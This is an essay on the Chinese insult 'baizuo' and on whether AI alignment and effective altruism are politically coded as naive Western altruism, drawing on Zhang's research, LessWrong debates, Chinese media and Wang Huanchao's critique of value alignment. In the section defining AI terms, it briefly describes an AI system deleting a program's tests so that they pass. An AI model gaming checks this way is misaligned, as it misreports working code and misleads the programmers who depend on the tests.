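# AI alignment as a "baizuo" concern: how AI safety is politically coded in China, the West and elsewhere

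## The word baizuo and the ideas it is applied to

Baizuo (白左, literally "white left") is a derogatory Chinese word for Western liberals and leftists. It spread on Chinese social media in the mid-2010s, mostly in arguments about refugees, Islam and Donald Trump. People now also apply it to anyone, Chinese or foreign, who strikes them as morally naive in the way they think Western progressives are. The closest English terms are "social justice warrior" and "libtard".

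AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The claim at issue is that people in China dismiss this work as a baizuo concern, a hobby for comfortable Westerners. The only clear documented link between the word and the field is a 2023 English-language thread on the forum LessWrong. The claim could still be true, since plenty of Chinese conversation never reaches English readers. But with so little direct evidence, a fair test has to start with what the word means and who uses it.

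### Origin and meaning

Accounts of the word's origin differ. The newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* traces it to a 2010 article by Li Shuo, a user of the social network Renren, called "The Fake Morality of the Western 'White Left' and the Chinese 'Patriotic Scientists'". Li criticized foreigners who came to China before 1949 to help the communist revolution, such as the American couple Erwin Engst and Joan Hinton. He complained that China had flown planeloads of real intellectuals to the United States and got back a few patriotic scientists and even fewer white leftists. Later users of the word had in mind pampered Westerners, unlike Engst and Hinton, who gave up America for Mao's China.

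Chenchen Zhang, a political scientist at Durham University whose work many English accounts of the word rely on, dates it later. In *The curious rise of the 'white left' as a Chinese internet insult*, Zhang (2017) wrote that the word had first appeared about two years earlier and tied its rise to the European refugee crisis. By her account, Angela Merkel was the first Western politician to get the label, for letting refugees into Germany, and the people who used it against her praised Hungary for its hard line. During the 2016 American election campaign, these critics discovered Trump, and Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton became the new prime examples of baizuo. Zhang found this odd, as neither had been especially humanitarian or kind to migrants.

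The sinologist Victor Mair published another account, from a Chinese correspondent, under the May 2017 Language Log post *White left*. According to the correspondent, baizuo was first used to distinguish Western-style leftists from the *Maozuo*, or "Mao left", and had no racial connotation. This is one person's memory, but the three accounts are compatible if an existing label became a popular insult around 2015, which seems most likely.

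The word's sound probably helped it catch on. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates Chinese political writing, notes in its glossary that *baizuo* puns on 白做 (to labour in vain) and 白痴 (idiot), so "useless left" or "imbecile left" would be fair translations.

To find out what the insult means, Zhang read a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora, with more than 400 answers on why people in China see educated Western elites as naive "white left". Users described people who care only about immigration, minorities, LGBT rights and the environment and have "no sense of real problems in the real world". They accused these people of campaigning for peace and equality to feel morally superior, tolerating backward Islamic values for the sake of multiculturalism, defending a welfare state that rewards the idle, and pitying the rest of the world while imagining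 themselves its saviours. Some of these charges are about bad policy, but more are about character, especially misplaced priorities and vanity about one's own goodness.

A second insult, shengmu (圣母, "holy mother"), developed alongside baizuo. It means a person with too much empathy, or with a showy and hypocritical kind of it. Zhang saw users apply both words to J. K. Rowling and Emma Watson, and also to volunteers, social workers and ordinary people, in Europe or in China, who had expressed sympathy for refugees. Shengmu does not refer to the West or to race, so it fits a soft-hearted neighbour as well as a foreign celebrity. A search for Chinese contempt towards people who worry about AI would have to include both words.

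### Who uses it, and for what

Zhang (2019) brought the subject into academic research with *Right-wing Populism with Chinese Characteristics?*, which appeared online that year and in print in 2020. She analysed 1,038 postings from a popular Chinese social media site about events such as the refugee crisis and the American election, reading them qualitatively for the identities that their writers built up as they argued. She found that the posters presented China as a nation racially superior to non-white immigrants and Muslims, and as a hard-headed state that, unlike a declining West, puts order and strength before freedom and equality. She calls this second outlook "realist authoritarianism". The posters attacked Western dominance but kept the ranking of races and civilisations that had come with it, and gave China a higher place in that ranking.

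Zhang describes the posters as well educated and well informed, which matches other accounts of Zhihu. *Can China Be Populist?*, Miao's study of 65 popular Zhihu answers about Trump's victory, cites reports that most of the site's users are students and white-collar professionals and that most live in developed cities. Posters nonetheless wrote as underdogs. One, whose answer received 5,000 upvotes, argued that people need first to stay alive, then to live well, and only then to help others. The poster complained that elites who had reached the last stage were scolding people still at the first.

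These samples show what popular posts look like, but not how many Chinese people agree with them. There are two reasons to be careful about generalising. First, Zhang pointed out in 2017 that under strict censorship, sneering at pluralism and tolerance is among the safest "critical" opinions a Chinese citizen can voice, and that nobody can tell how many posts come from commentators paid by the government. Second, The China Project's *Jordan Peterson and China's 'white left'* (2018) reports the media researcher Fang Kecheng's view that people who live or have lived overseas largely drive the movement against the white left. Attacking one side in Western racial and immigration politics takes some knowledge of it, however partial, and most people in China have none. Fang singled out Chinese workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the American AI industry is also based, so some of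 those best placed to call alignment researchers baizuo may be their own colleagues and neighbours.

The same article plays down how widespread anti-baizuo sentiment is. A study group for Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist whom anti-baizuo posters admired, had just over a hundred members on the Chinese site Douban, where the most popular group for Michel Foucault had 13,000. But by the time Zhang returned to the subject some years later, the baizuo topic on Zhihu had gathered about 266,000 "discussions". Although this is a count of posts rather than people, it is too high for a fringe topic.

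Zhang (2024), in *Race, gender, and Occidentalism in global reactionary discourses*, examined the 40 most upvoted answers under the topic and the 300 most upvoted answers to a single question, why some Chinese people despise the Western baizuo. She concluded that what the word refers to is unstable and matters less than what a speaker can do with it. A speaker can use it to present any group or value as elitist, privileged, condescending or manipulative, often without saying exactly who is meant. There is therefore no fixed list of baizuo causes to check alignment against, and any cause can become one if enough people find the accusation useful.

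Some contrasts recur across the posts. Zhang describes a strong current of what Chinese users call the "industrial party" (*gongyedang*), a loose online school of thought that judges societies by their technology and industry. Its adherents treat science, engineering, competition and growth as good, and compassion, welfare, activism and the humanities as bad. One poster credited "STEM thinking" in China's government with keeping the country from having too many shengmus, and another called Norway the global headquarters of baizuos and shengmus. Not every user of the word supports the government. Zhang also read dissident liberal intellectuals who admire Trump and want China to democratise, and they gave much the same account of a West ruined by immigration and leftist culture.

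Her 2026 book, *Easting the West: Theorizing the Postliberal Conjuncture from China*, examines how a discourse with so much racism in it can sound anti-imperialist. She argues that the Chinese right has borrowed the language of postcolonial criticism, which was developed to attack hierarchies between peoples, and uses it to defend new ones. A nationalist can say, with some justice, that Western standards cast China as the barbarian, and then demand a better place in the hierarchy instead of an end to it. The same language is also used to discredit activists at home. In a published conversation with Wang, also titled *Easting the West*, Zhang described an influential online commentator who attacked "white feminism" and "white labour movements" as tools of foreign imperialists because the state did not guide them. She also mentioned "moral hijacking", the complaint that do-gooders impose their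 views on everyone else.

### Why left and right do not translate

"Left" and "right" have different meanings in China and the West, so it can be misleading to picture Chinese people who mock the "white left" as conservatives, as Western readers probably will. The Center for Strategic Translation explains that the Chinese left stands for nostalgia for Mao, strong nationalism and hostility to capitalist enterprise, while the right stands for markets, civil liberties and a more cosmopolitan outlook. Popula (2018) describes Chinese leftists who feel they must add that they mean the Western left, so that nobody takes them for nationalists.

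*China's Ideological Spectrum* (Pan and Xu, 2018) looks for this pattern in a large online survey about politics, the economy, nationalism and social values. Respondents who preferred authoritarian rule were more likely to support nationalism, state intervention in the economy and traditional social values. Those who preferred democratic institutions were more likely to support market reform, and less likely to be nationalist or traditional. This second set of views was more common among richer and better-educated respondents and in more developed provinces. Individual views were only loosely correlated, so these are tendencies rather than two distinct camps. The pattern still differs from the American one, in which support for markets usually goes with traditional values and support for state intervention with progressive ones. A Western progressive who wants minority rights and a bigger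 welfare state therefore does not fit neatly at either end of the Chinese scale.

In Sixth Tone's *'White Left'*, Dylan Levi King argued in 2017 that the abuse of the white left comes from the Chinese left, whose members despise Western progressives for fussing over identity while leaving capitalism alone. He relied mainly on a long essay by a Weibo user called "Fantasy Lover Mr. Liu", who praised Marx and Mao. Zhang had read the same essay, which Weibo users shared more than 7,000 times, as an attack on a demonised West and found it ridiculous. Her evidence is much broader than King's, which consists of that essay and a dinner with graduate students in Nanjing. But her remarks in the 2026 conversation partly support him. She says that anti-baizuo posts mix narratives of left and right. Some users object that Western movements are not the real left and distract from class struggle, while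 others think the weak deserve their fate.

A separate study by the sociologist Yinxian Zhang, on how the Chinese public and Chinese officials write about the United States, supports this. Popular writing blended left-wing and right-wing populism and blamed both liberal elites and capitalism for American decline. Official writing criticised American social problems in terms closer to those of Western liberals, but blamed democracy for them. A Chinese official and a Chinese internet user can therefore disagree about Western progressives while both being patriotic, so the insult should not be taken as the government's view on AI or anything else.

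### The word in American politics

The term reached English readers mainly through Zhang's 2017 article, and the far right took to it within days. Mair's post quotes John Derbyshire, a writer for the anti-immigration site VDARE, hoping that baizuo would catch on in English because "You can never have enough scornful terms for your enemies." RADII's *Baizuo* reported that the term soon had an entry in Urban Dictionary, though Mair's readers had thought it had no chance of catching on. The conservative writer Rod Dreher later coined "baizuocracy".

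Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, did the most to bring the word to a wide audience. King had already named him in 2017 among those pleased with it, and The China Project describes a segment from that November in which Carlson cited Zhang's article and recalled Trump's remark that the Chinese are laughing at Americans. He discussed the word at greater length on 19 March 2021 (some accounts wrongly say 2020), the week of a bad-tempered meeting between American and Chinese diplomats in Alaska. According to Fox News's published text, Carlson told viewers that the Chinese "have a name for our self-hating professional class" and read out a definition that he credited to "Chinese state media". The wording is almost exactly Zhang's summary of those Zhihu answers, so however it reached him, Carlson presented a critic's summary of anonymous posts as an official Chinese view.

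Zhang's 2024 article quotes two remarks that show how closely the two conversations had come to resemble each other. In 2019 a Zhihu user wrote with pride that while China works on its manufacturing strategy, Americans argue over genders for the bathroom. In 2023 the Republican politician Nikki Haley made a similar comparison in alarm, complaining that China was building missiles while Americans argued over gender pronouns, and that China was laughing.

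American use of the word complicates English-language claims about what "the Chinese" find baizuo. Americans use it in their own domestic politics, and the United States has its own dispute over "woke AI". When an American reports that people in China laugh at some progressive cause, the report may reflect the speaker's opinion of the cause more than opinion in China.

### The AI terms

Alignment, in the sense given above, is a narrow technical aim. If a programmer asks an AI system to make a failing program pass its tests, the system might delete the tests, which follows the instruction literally but is not what the programmer intended. Alignment researchers want to prevent this. The intention does not have to be kind or progressive, and an army or a censor needs aligned systems as much as a charity does.

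Value alignment is more demanding because it aims for AI systems to act on human values, even in cases that no instruction covers. People disagree about values, both within and between countries, which raises the question of whose values the systems should act on. A system could serve its owner faithfully and still be misaligned in everyone else's view.

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It covers accidents, deliberate misuse by criminals or states, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Alignment is only one part of AI safety, so someone trying to stop bioterrorists from using AI works on safety but may never work on alignment.

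Anquan (安全) is the usual Chinese translation of both "safety" and "security", which English speakers distinguish roughly as protection from accidents and protection from enemies. A Chinese text that calls for "AI anquan" may be about loss of control, or about data leaks, foreign hackers or content that the authorities consider a threat to stability, and readers can only tell which from the context. An official's support for AI anquan is therefore weak evidence of whether he worries about the same things as a researcher in London or San Francisco.

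Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, founded in Britain and the United States, whose members try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or time. Many believe that the welfare of distant strangers and of people not yet born counts as much as that of their neighbours. EA donors have funded much early AI safety work. Of the ideas discussed here, EA comes closest to the Zhihu portrait of the Westerner who wants to save the world, so it is the most likely link between the insult and AI safety.

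### Four complaints

Someone who dismisses AI safety as a concern of baizuo, or people like them, may be making one or more of four complaints, each of which calls for different evidence and a different answer.

One complaint is that the messenger is foreign and odd. Listeners often judge a message by what they know about the speaker, which researchers call a source cue, and "rich Californian with unusual ideas about the future" is a strong cue. This complaint leaves open whether AI is dangerous, and it should weaken when a respected Chinese scientist gives the same warning. The baizuo stereotype also fits alignment researchers poorly, because posters in Zhang's 2024 sample placed leftists in the humanities and said they do not learn science or engineering, while alignment is largely the work of people with technical training.

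The complaint about motive is closest to the core meaning of baizuo and shengmu. Critics say that people concerned about AI safety are naive, and that they worry about remote or imaginary suffering because they have no real problems and like to feel good. Miao's ladder of needs expresses it well. The complaint is strongest against AI safety presented as compassion for future generations or humanity at large, and much weaker against someone whose stated concern is their own survival.

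A third person may accept that AI systems need values but object that the values on offer are Western. This dispute over value alignment presupposes that alignment in the narrow sense is worth having, since a government can't give a system its preferred values without some way to make the system keep to them. China's own answer is the core socialist values, the official list that public generative AI services must uphold. "Moral hijacking" also belongs here when the fear is that foreigners will build their morality into everyone's AI systems.

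The last complaint is that the cause serves a rival state. The posts about climate activism in Zhang's 2024 material are a close precedent. A Zhihu user whose answer won over 22,000 upvotes wrote, in the voice of a tourist back from Cambodia, that if such countries developed he would have nowhere to enjoy unspoilt nature so cheaply. Others said outright that Western environmentalists want to hold back the industry of poor countries to keep their own dominance. The same argument applies to AI with little change if computing power replaces heavy industry. It is hard to reconcile with the complaint about motive, because a person who schemes for national advantage isn't naive. One of the most popular answers in the sample, with more than 12,000 upvotes, dealt with this by dividing the white left into a ruling class that uses progressive slogans as political capital and the innocents who believe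 those slogans.

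## The view that alignment is naive Western altruism

The fullest statement of this view is in two English posts on LessWrong, where much of the early debate about AI alignment took place. The writer uses the name Lao Mein and presents himself as a Chinese person living in China. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* came out on 25 April 2023, and *AI Safety in China* followed on 22 May with an edited summary of his views.

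Lao Mein was responding to some Western readers who took a recent Chinese proposal as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to restrict AI. China's internet regulator had drafted rules for generative AI that April. Lao Mein replied that none of these readers understood China well. A government can regulate nuclear power at home without wanting to give up nuclear weapons, and he thought the draft rules were likewise no sign that Beijing wanted a treaty. He wrote that nobody in China was talking about it and that people were instead discussing how bad Baidu's language model was compared with ChatGPT.

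### Lao Mein's case

Lao Mein's argument starts from a distrust of altruism. He had heard Chinese people say that an American who went to college to change the world was being childishly naive, and he described this as a very common view. "We hold volunteering in contempt," he told one commenter. He explained that people who work extra hard at their jobs are admired and paid for it, but that people whose time was worth anything wouldn't give it away to a local charity. He had the same low opinion of donations. Many people in China remember living on much less only a few years ago. His whole family had once managed on a fraction of $12,000 a year, and he saw no reason to give his earnings to people who lived better than that.

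Another participant, commenting on the second post, gave a historical reason that makes this attitude easier to respect. Most Chinese families, this person wrote, have recent memories of being duped in the name of the general good by sophisticated people who claimed to be selfless and morally superior. The participant named no events, but families who lived through the Great Leap Forward or the Cultural Revolution could supply some. On this account, the distrust applies to *proclaimed* altruism, and the participant expected most people to have nothing against genuine altruists who claimed no status or moral authority. That fits the word shengmu, an insult aimed largely at showiness.

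Lao Mein called effective altruism (EA) "a toxic brand in China" and blamed the idea of altruism itself, rather than any of the movement's causes. He also complained that EA organisations applied vague "purity tests" by wanting to hire only people who would never work on making AI more capable, which he said Chinese researchers found repugnant. Most of the good jobs for young engineers are in that work, which helps explain the reaction.

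The lack of jobs is the second part of the case. Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China worked in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most in EA, and that fewer than ten of them worked on technical alignment. The rest did "field-building", or persuading other people to enter the field. He knew of only one group doing technical work, CSAGI, whose founder, Zhu Xiaohu, was paying for everything himself. Zhu confirmed in the comments that a lack of money was slowing the research.

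When Lao Mein raised AI risk with his coworkers, they said it sounded interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid a lot, then went back to their tasks. They didn't deny the risk or play it down. He thought well-paid researchers would make people take the field seriously, and that without them it looked like play-acting.

According to Lao Mein, Chinese officials rely on experts and on the leading thinkers in a field. Asked how ideas reach the Party, he listed expert opinion, conversations with engineer friends, the general mood among scientists and articles by influential writers. In 2023, he believed, none of these channels carried much worry about AI. His argument is stronger than a complaint about national character because it connects distrust of altruists to what officials hear. In his account, people distrust altruists, so a field run by altruists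 attracts few Chinese researchers. The field therefore has no eminent Chinese experts, and officials who listen to Chinese experts don't hear the case for it.

He compared the situation to the king of Saudi Arabia calling the American president to negotiate restrictions on social media, in order to prevent the end times foretold in the Abrahamic religions. The president's advisers would not believe that social media could cause the apocalypse. The president would notice that the restrictions fell on an important American industry, and would wonder whether the king was deluded or had an ulterior motive, even if the king was sincere. A Chinese leader who got a call from Washington about human extinction would be in the same position, with more grounds for suspicion, because the United States was trying hard at the time to hold back Chinese AI.

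The story doesn't depend on altruism, since the call would go just as badly if the king were trying to save himself. It fails because the listener's own experts don't share the belief, so the analogy illustrates the complaint about the messenger better than the one about motive. The analogy is also weak because no adviser can check a prophecy, while Chinese computer scientists can read the arguments about AI and judge for themselves. If enough of them came to agree, the call would no longer sound absurd.

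### Where the word comes in

Neither post uses the word baizuo (白左), but a commenter on the first does. By the commenter's account, as a self-described Westerner who had done business in China and had Chinese friends, Chinese people used to think that Western ideals sounded nice but that Westerners were hypocritical about them. According to the comment, a newer view had started to spread about ten years earlier, that many young Westerners mean what they say and are "just crazy in an ideological way" about things that can't work. The commenter put "白左, etc" in brackets after this view. Lao Mein replied that he fully endorsed the comment.

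A Chinese user agreed that baizuo describes one Chinese reaction to sincere Western idealism. That is some evidence, and the same reaction could plausibly extend to alignment. Many of the people who worry about AI are young, Western and sincere, and a global pause on AI development could easily look unworkable. But neither participant in the exchange made that connection in writing. The comment is about Western ideas in general, and the commenter had no doubt seen others use the word before applying it here.

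The commenter, the only one to use the insult, nevertheless thought that China's leaders could take AI risk seriously and might be better placed than Western ones to deal with it. Most senior leaders were engineers, the commenter wrote, and could follow a technical argument about cause and effect without specialists to explain it. They could also carry out plans over decades, yet change course fast once they had decided. The commenter remembered paying rent with shoeboxes full of 100-yuan notes, and then watching the country go nearly cashless almost overnight. Emotional appeals from Western intellectuals failed, according to the comment, but arguments about safety and knock-on effects got a fair hearing in private.

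The commenter also uses the word a little differently from Zhang's Zhihu posters, who accused the white left of vanity. The commenter links it to people who really believe in their causes. This difference matters for AI safety because critics can ignore a warning from someone who is only showing off, but if the person is sincere, they have to explain what the warning gets wrong.

Lao Mein argued that people in China were put off by the people associated with AI safety, not by the idea itself, and he wanted the field to cut its ties with EA. "AI safety isn't even a weird concept here," reads one of the replies to the first post, which adds that people talk about it, think it over briefly and mostly forget it, as they would a new book by the investor Peter Thiel. The second post repeats that the idea seems less weird in China than in the West. On this view, alignment is not itself a baizuo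 concern, but its only advocates are baizuo-like people who put others off it.

Lao Mein's best example of bad salesmanship is a long Harry Potter fan fiction novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who did most to start the alignment field. The novel drew many readers into the field, but after seeing somebody propose a Chinese translation as a "moonshot idea", Lao Mein begged them never to do it. Another participant pointed out that a translation already existed and had fairly good reviews. A third, who had long experience of China, agreed that the book was cringeworthy but also called it glorious, and said it divided English readers too.

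Forum participants who wrote as Chinese also disagreed about EA. One thought that people in China would reject its stranger parts, such as uploading minds to computers or minimising suffering, but would respond to a plain argument for the survival of the species. Another replied that mind uploading was far easier to sell than ending factory farming. They had no problem with the technology but found the altruism embarrassing, and said that people selling altruism were probably in a doomsday cult, "e.g. Catholicism". Since the two disagreed about which parts of EA would put people off, neither can be taken to speak for China as a whole.

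### The replies

The most damaging reply came from a reader who complained that the first post had "~0 evidence", for instance from Chinese newspapers, and very little argument. The claims were empirical, so readers needed sources to judge how far to believe them. A reply in the second thread promised a detailed post, with many citations, on why altruism in general suits China badly, but neither post contains such citations. Lao Mein had looked through Chinese forums on EA, rationality and AI safety, but he described them as mostly expatriates writing in English and admitted that he should probably dig deeper to find native Chinese discussions. His view of ordinary opinion came from daily life and from talking to colleagues. This is some evidence, since he lived in China and most of his critics did not, but it reflects only one person's circle.

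Other commenters tried to supply evidence with stories about strangers in need. One linked to an article about Wang Yue, a two-year-old girl who was run over by two vehicles in 2011 while 18 people went past without helping. The article reported a survey in which 71 per cent thought the passers-by had been afraid of getting into trouble. It also described a Nanjing court case in which an injured woman sued the man who had taken her to hospital, and won. These stories are weak support for Lao Mein's view. People who fear a lawsuit may admire kindness and still not help, and neither story suggests that the bystanders thought helping was naive.

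Suspicion of proclaimed altruism also exists outside China. One commenter on the second post wrote, as a personal opinion, that proclaimed altruism is almost always false, and cited Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed six months earlier. Bankman-Fried had been the public face of effective altruism (EA) and was later convicted of fraud. According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the collapse badly damaged the movement. Many Westerners considered EA a toxic brand in 2023, so Chinese distrust of it at the time may have had as much to do with the news as with culture. A LessWrong moderator replied to the remarks about volunteering that EA also considers it naive to volunteer at a local charity. The movement grew out of impatience with giving that makes the giver feel good but achieves little, which is similar to what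 Zhihu users say about shengmus.

The best counter-evidence from inside China came from a Chinese participant who had not lived there since 2015 and admitted to being out of touch. This person recognised some of what Lao Mein described but denied that it was the dominant attitude, and knew many young people who cared about equality, freedom and altruism. The Chinese magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had recently interviewed the participant about AI safety. The interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and a few readers got in touch because they were interested in EA or AI safety. One interview proves little about China as a whole, and people who read and comment on an article about AI safety are not a random sample. The response is still some evidence against the idea that the subject repels Chinese audiences, and it includes a figure, which most claims in the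 thread do not.

The same comments contain two smaller pieces of evidence. A European campaigner reported that a Chinese academic newspaper had approached him and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy after they wrote for *Time*, and had published their article on the risk of human extinction from AI. Another participant had found an article of early April 2023 in the *National Business Daily*, in which several Chinese academics discussed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development and were unimpressed by it. One said that GPT-4 only does what people tell it to, and another that human intelligence is a limit, like the speed of light, that computers can't pass. The participant noted that Western researchers said much the same. These academics dismissed AI risk because they thought the machines too limited, and the participant's summary doesn't mention them mocking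 the signatories' compassion or politics.

Some replies offered more mundane explanations for the lack of AI safety work in China. One commenter blamed the language barrier almost entirely, and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once somebody presented the arguments competently. Another, who evidently knew the EA organisers in China, described a team of about ten people who had been "plugging away" for a few years without enough money or talent. Such a team would struggle to build a research field in any country, so years of effort without results are weak evidence for Lao Mein's inference that the message was repellent. Chinese AI researchers read English papers all the time, so the language explanation works better for the general public and officials than for the experts on whom Lao Mein's argument depends.

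One critic thought the second post contradicted itself. It says that Chinese elites think like engineers and take ideas seriously, but also that they would treat an American president's argument about AI as they would a Saudi king's prophecy. A reply defending the post argued that rational arguments can influence Beijing, but mostly when Chinese experts make them. It added that if Beijing had asked Washington for AI disarmament in 2001, the Americans would have suspected either manipulation or "a special Chinese brand of crazy". The reply resolves the contradiction, but the post's case then depends entirely on what Chinese experts believe.

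About a week after the second post, an American organisation released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A commenter noted that "some big names from China" had signed it and asked Lao Mein whether this changed his mind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) confirms that high-level figures from China's AI community signed the statement and took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. It traces this interest to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, well before Lao Mein wrote.

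In his first post, Lao Mein had already warned that Chinese scientists know to say the right words, such as "diversity" and "inclusion", to get published in the West. That explains a polite sentence in a journal article better than it explains this statement, which nobody had to sign to get published. Still, signing a statement is easy, and a few eminent signatories don't make up a research field. Concordia AI, which Lao Mein called the only significant group in China, was much more optimistic a year later. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with two of its staff, introduces Chinese AI safety and governance as "much more advanced" than people generally appreciate. Concordia's job is to promote the field, so its optimism calls for some caution, but Chinese safety research did grow after 2023, and the headcount of 10 to 20 applies only to spring of that year.

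### Looking for the insult in Chinese

Any criticism of alignment researchers as baizuo in China would presumably appear in Chinese-language discussion. An obvious occasion for it was November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators blamed the movement. Anthropic is another natural target because it has the closest links to the movement of any American AI company.

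A brief search found no examples of this usage. The queries paired 白左 with the Chinese terms for alignment and effective altruism and with Anthropic, and 圣母 with effective altruism and the OpenAI board. None returned posts from Zhihu, Weibo or WeChat, where people would be most likely to use such words, so the result is very weak evidence about how common the usage is. Someone with proper access to those platforms could settle the question in an afternoon, but until then the claim should count as undocumented.

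Better evidence about the general tone of Chinese coverage comes from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), which describes a study of 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. The essays included *AI 2027*, a scenario of an American-Chinese race to superintelligence, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The researcher, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essays' claims, and described the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". An influential WeChat account called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although his essay treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat.

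Zhihu, where Zhang collected many attacks on the white left, had the liveliest discussions. Threads there about Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views, and those about *AI 2027* nearly 200,000. One user took the danger seriously enough to compare humanity to passengers in the back of a car, still discussing where to eat when the front has already gone over the cliff.

The study is limited evidence on this point. It did not look for baizuo or any other insult, and a writer who privately thinks an essay silly can still summarise it neutrally. The Chinese versions were also tamer than the originals. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and one financial outlet translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party. Readers who never saw those passages had less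 reason to take offence. Still, the researcher reports no contempt for naive Westerners in the 61 articles and posts, and some should have appeared if it were the usual Chinese reaction to AI safety.

Some Chinese-language writing is hostile to AI safety, but the available examples don't accuse it of naive altruism. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, 白士泮 and 石建政 discussed the company's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. In *Anthropic上市* ("Anthropic goes public"), published in a Singapore newspaper, they used the American author Cal Newport's phrase "doom marketing". They argued that the more a company stresses that its technology might destroy the world, the more powerful and unmissable the technology seems, so the warning may help to raise the share price. Their complaint about Anthropic's motives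 was thus an accusation of cunning. They also took the danger seriously enough to ask why a question about human survival should be left to investors.

The Hong Kong news site HK01 ran a much angrier piece for the day of the listing, 19 November. *起底Anthropic（一）* ("Exposing Anthropic, part one") opens a six-part series by a group called 心智觀察所. It calls Anthropic an "ideological monster" and effective altruism (EA) a new cult from the San Francisco Bay Area. The article argues that the tycoons of America's Gilded Age at least believed in gold and dollars, while Anthropic runs on an end-times theology meant to take over people's minds and the course of history. Its main evidence is a 2011 planning chart by Geoff Anders, an early EA organiser. The article describes the chart as leading from philosophical method through recruitment, training and earning money from business to winning elections,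 with an optimal world in the final box. It concedes that mainstream EA later dropped Anders, but insists that the traits he gave the movement lived on.

This article is about as hostile as writing on EA gets, but it portrays people who are rich, disciplined and frighteningly good at politics, rather than the soft, impractical baizuo of Zhihu. It recalls the older contempt only once, when it says that in 2011 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and their future colleague Holden Karnofsky were still "generating electricity with love" (用愛發電), Chinese internet slang for working unpaid out of enthusiasm.

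American critics also call EA a cult, and AFP quotes a White House memo that accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". That charge of misplaced compassion is closer to what Chinese users mean by shengmu than anything in HK01's account of the chart. One furious article can't show what most Chinese readers think, and its writers seem to feel outnumbered. They complain that Anthropic takes pride in shutting out Chinese users yet has won many admirers among the big influencer accounts on the Chinese-language internet.

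## The view that alignment imposes Western values

HK01's series accused Anthropic of trying to take over people's minds. Chinese philosophers and technology researchers have criticized such companies more calmly. They object to value alignment, starting with the question of whose values an AI system should have, and most of their arguments would apply even if everyone in the field were sincere and competent.

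### Wang Huanchao's "pseudo-concept"

The most sweeping version of this view comes from Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute, part of one of China's largest technology companies. He calls value alignment a "pseudo-concept" in a 2026 essay, which Zilan Qian published in an AI-generated English translation. Wang had defended the idea two years earlier but now thinks it would be better to admit that it has failed.

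Wang begins by arguing that aligning a machine with values requires a stable set of values and a way to copy them into the machine. He doubts that any such set exists. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued in 1958 that people's ultimate values, such as liberty, equality, security and loyalty, conflict with each other and that no common measure can rank them. If Berlin was right, no correct trade-off exists for better engineering to find.

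Wang objects to the usual training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Wang says this reduces complex ethical judgements to a set of preferences. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a written list of principles. Wang says a word like "fair" on such a list hides an old dispute over whether it means that everyone goes through the same procedure or that everyone ends up with a just share. In Wang's view, the company has to pick one of these meanings and does so without saying it has.

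Wang then argues that "humanity" has neither a shared address nor an elected spokesperson. When OpenAI or Anthropic promises to align AI with human values, he says, a few private firms on the American West Coast are in effect signing a contract for the whole species. He calls this "value ghostwriting". He considers a possible defence based on John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. A small group could choose fairly for everyone under those conditions. Wang replies that AI companies have no such veil, and that the people choosing are executives and contractors who represent nobody.

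Wang's last objection is that AI is changing human values while engineers try to copy them. A person talks to a few thousand people in a lifetime, while an AI system can talk to hundreds of millions, and its users pick up its habits of expression. Wang describes the style that companies have trained into their systems as "mild, balanced, politically correct", which is the closest he comes to the mockery of the baizuo.

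He concludes that much of this work is "alignment theatre", a phrase modelled on "security theatre", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for airport checks that reassure passengers without stopping terrorists. He argues that alignment calms the public, gives investors a story about compliance and keeps safety-minded staff from leaving for competitors. He is questioning companies' motives, but like critics who allege "doom marketing", he accuses them of calculation rather than soft-heartedness.

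Wang wants to replace alignment with deliberation. Alignment, as he defines it, assumes that a target exists and that engineers can get closer and closer to it. Deliberation assumes that people have to keep working out the target together, with everyone affected taking part. He makes four practical proposals:

- People should drop dramatic terms such as "superintelligence" from public debate and discuss problems that they can already observe.
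- Any document that claims to represent human values should name its drafters, list who took part and explain how it resolves conflicts.
- Sociologists, educators, anthropologists and clinical psychologists, rather than AI engineers, should lead research into how AI changes people.
- Companies should publish their spending on alignment, including computing power, in a form that outsiders can compare with spending on products.

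The published replies are short. In footnotes to the translation, Qian agrees that humanity is not a single subject but thinks the charge of theatre is too harsh, because alignment researchers do "real and very important work". Qian also doubts that governments should deal only with problems they can already see, because policy takes time to make and AI develops quickly. A reader commented that Wang had identified some legitimate frustrations but couldn't offer a better solution.

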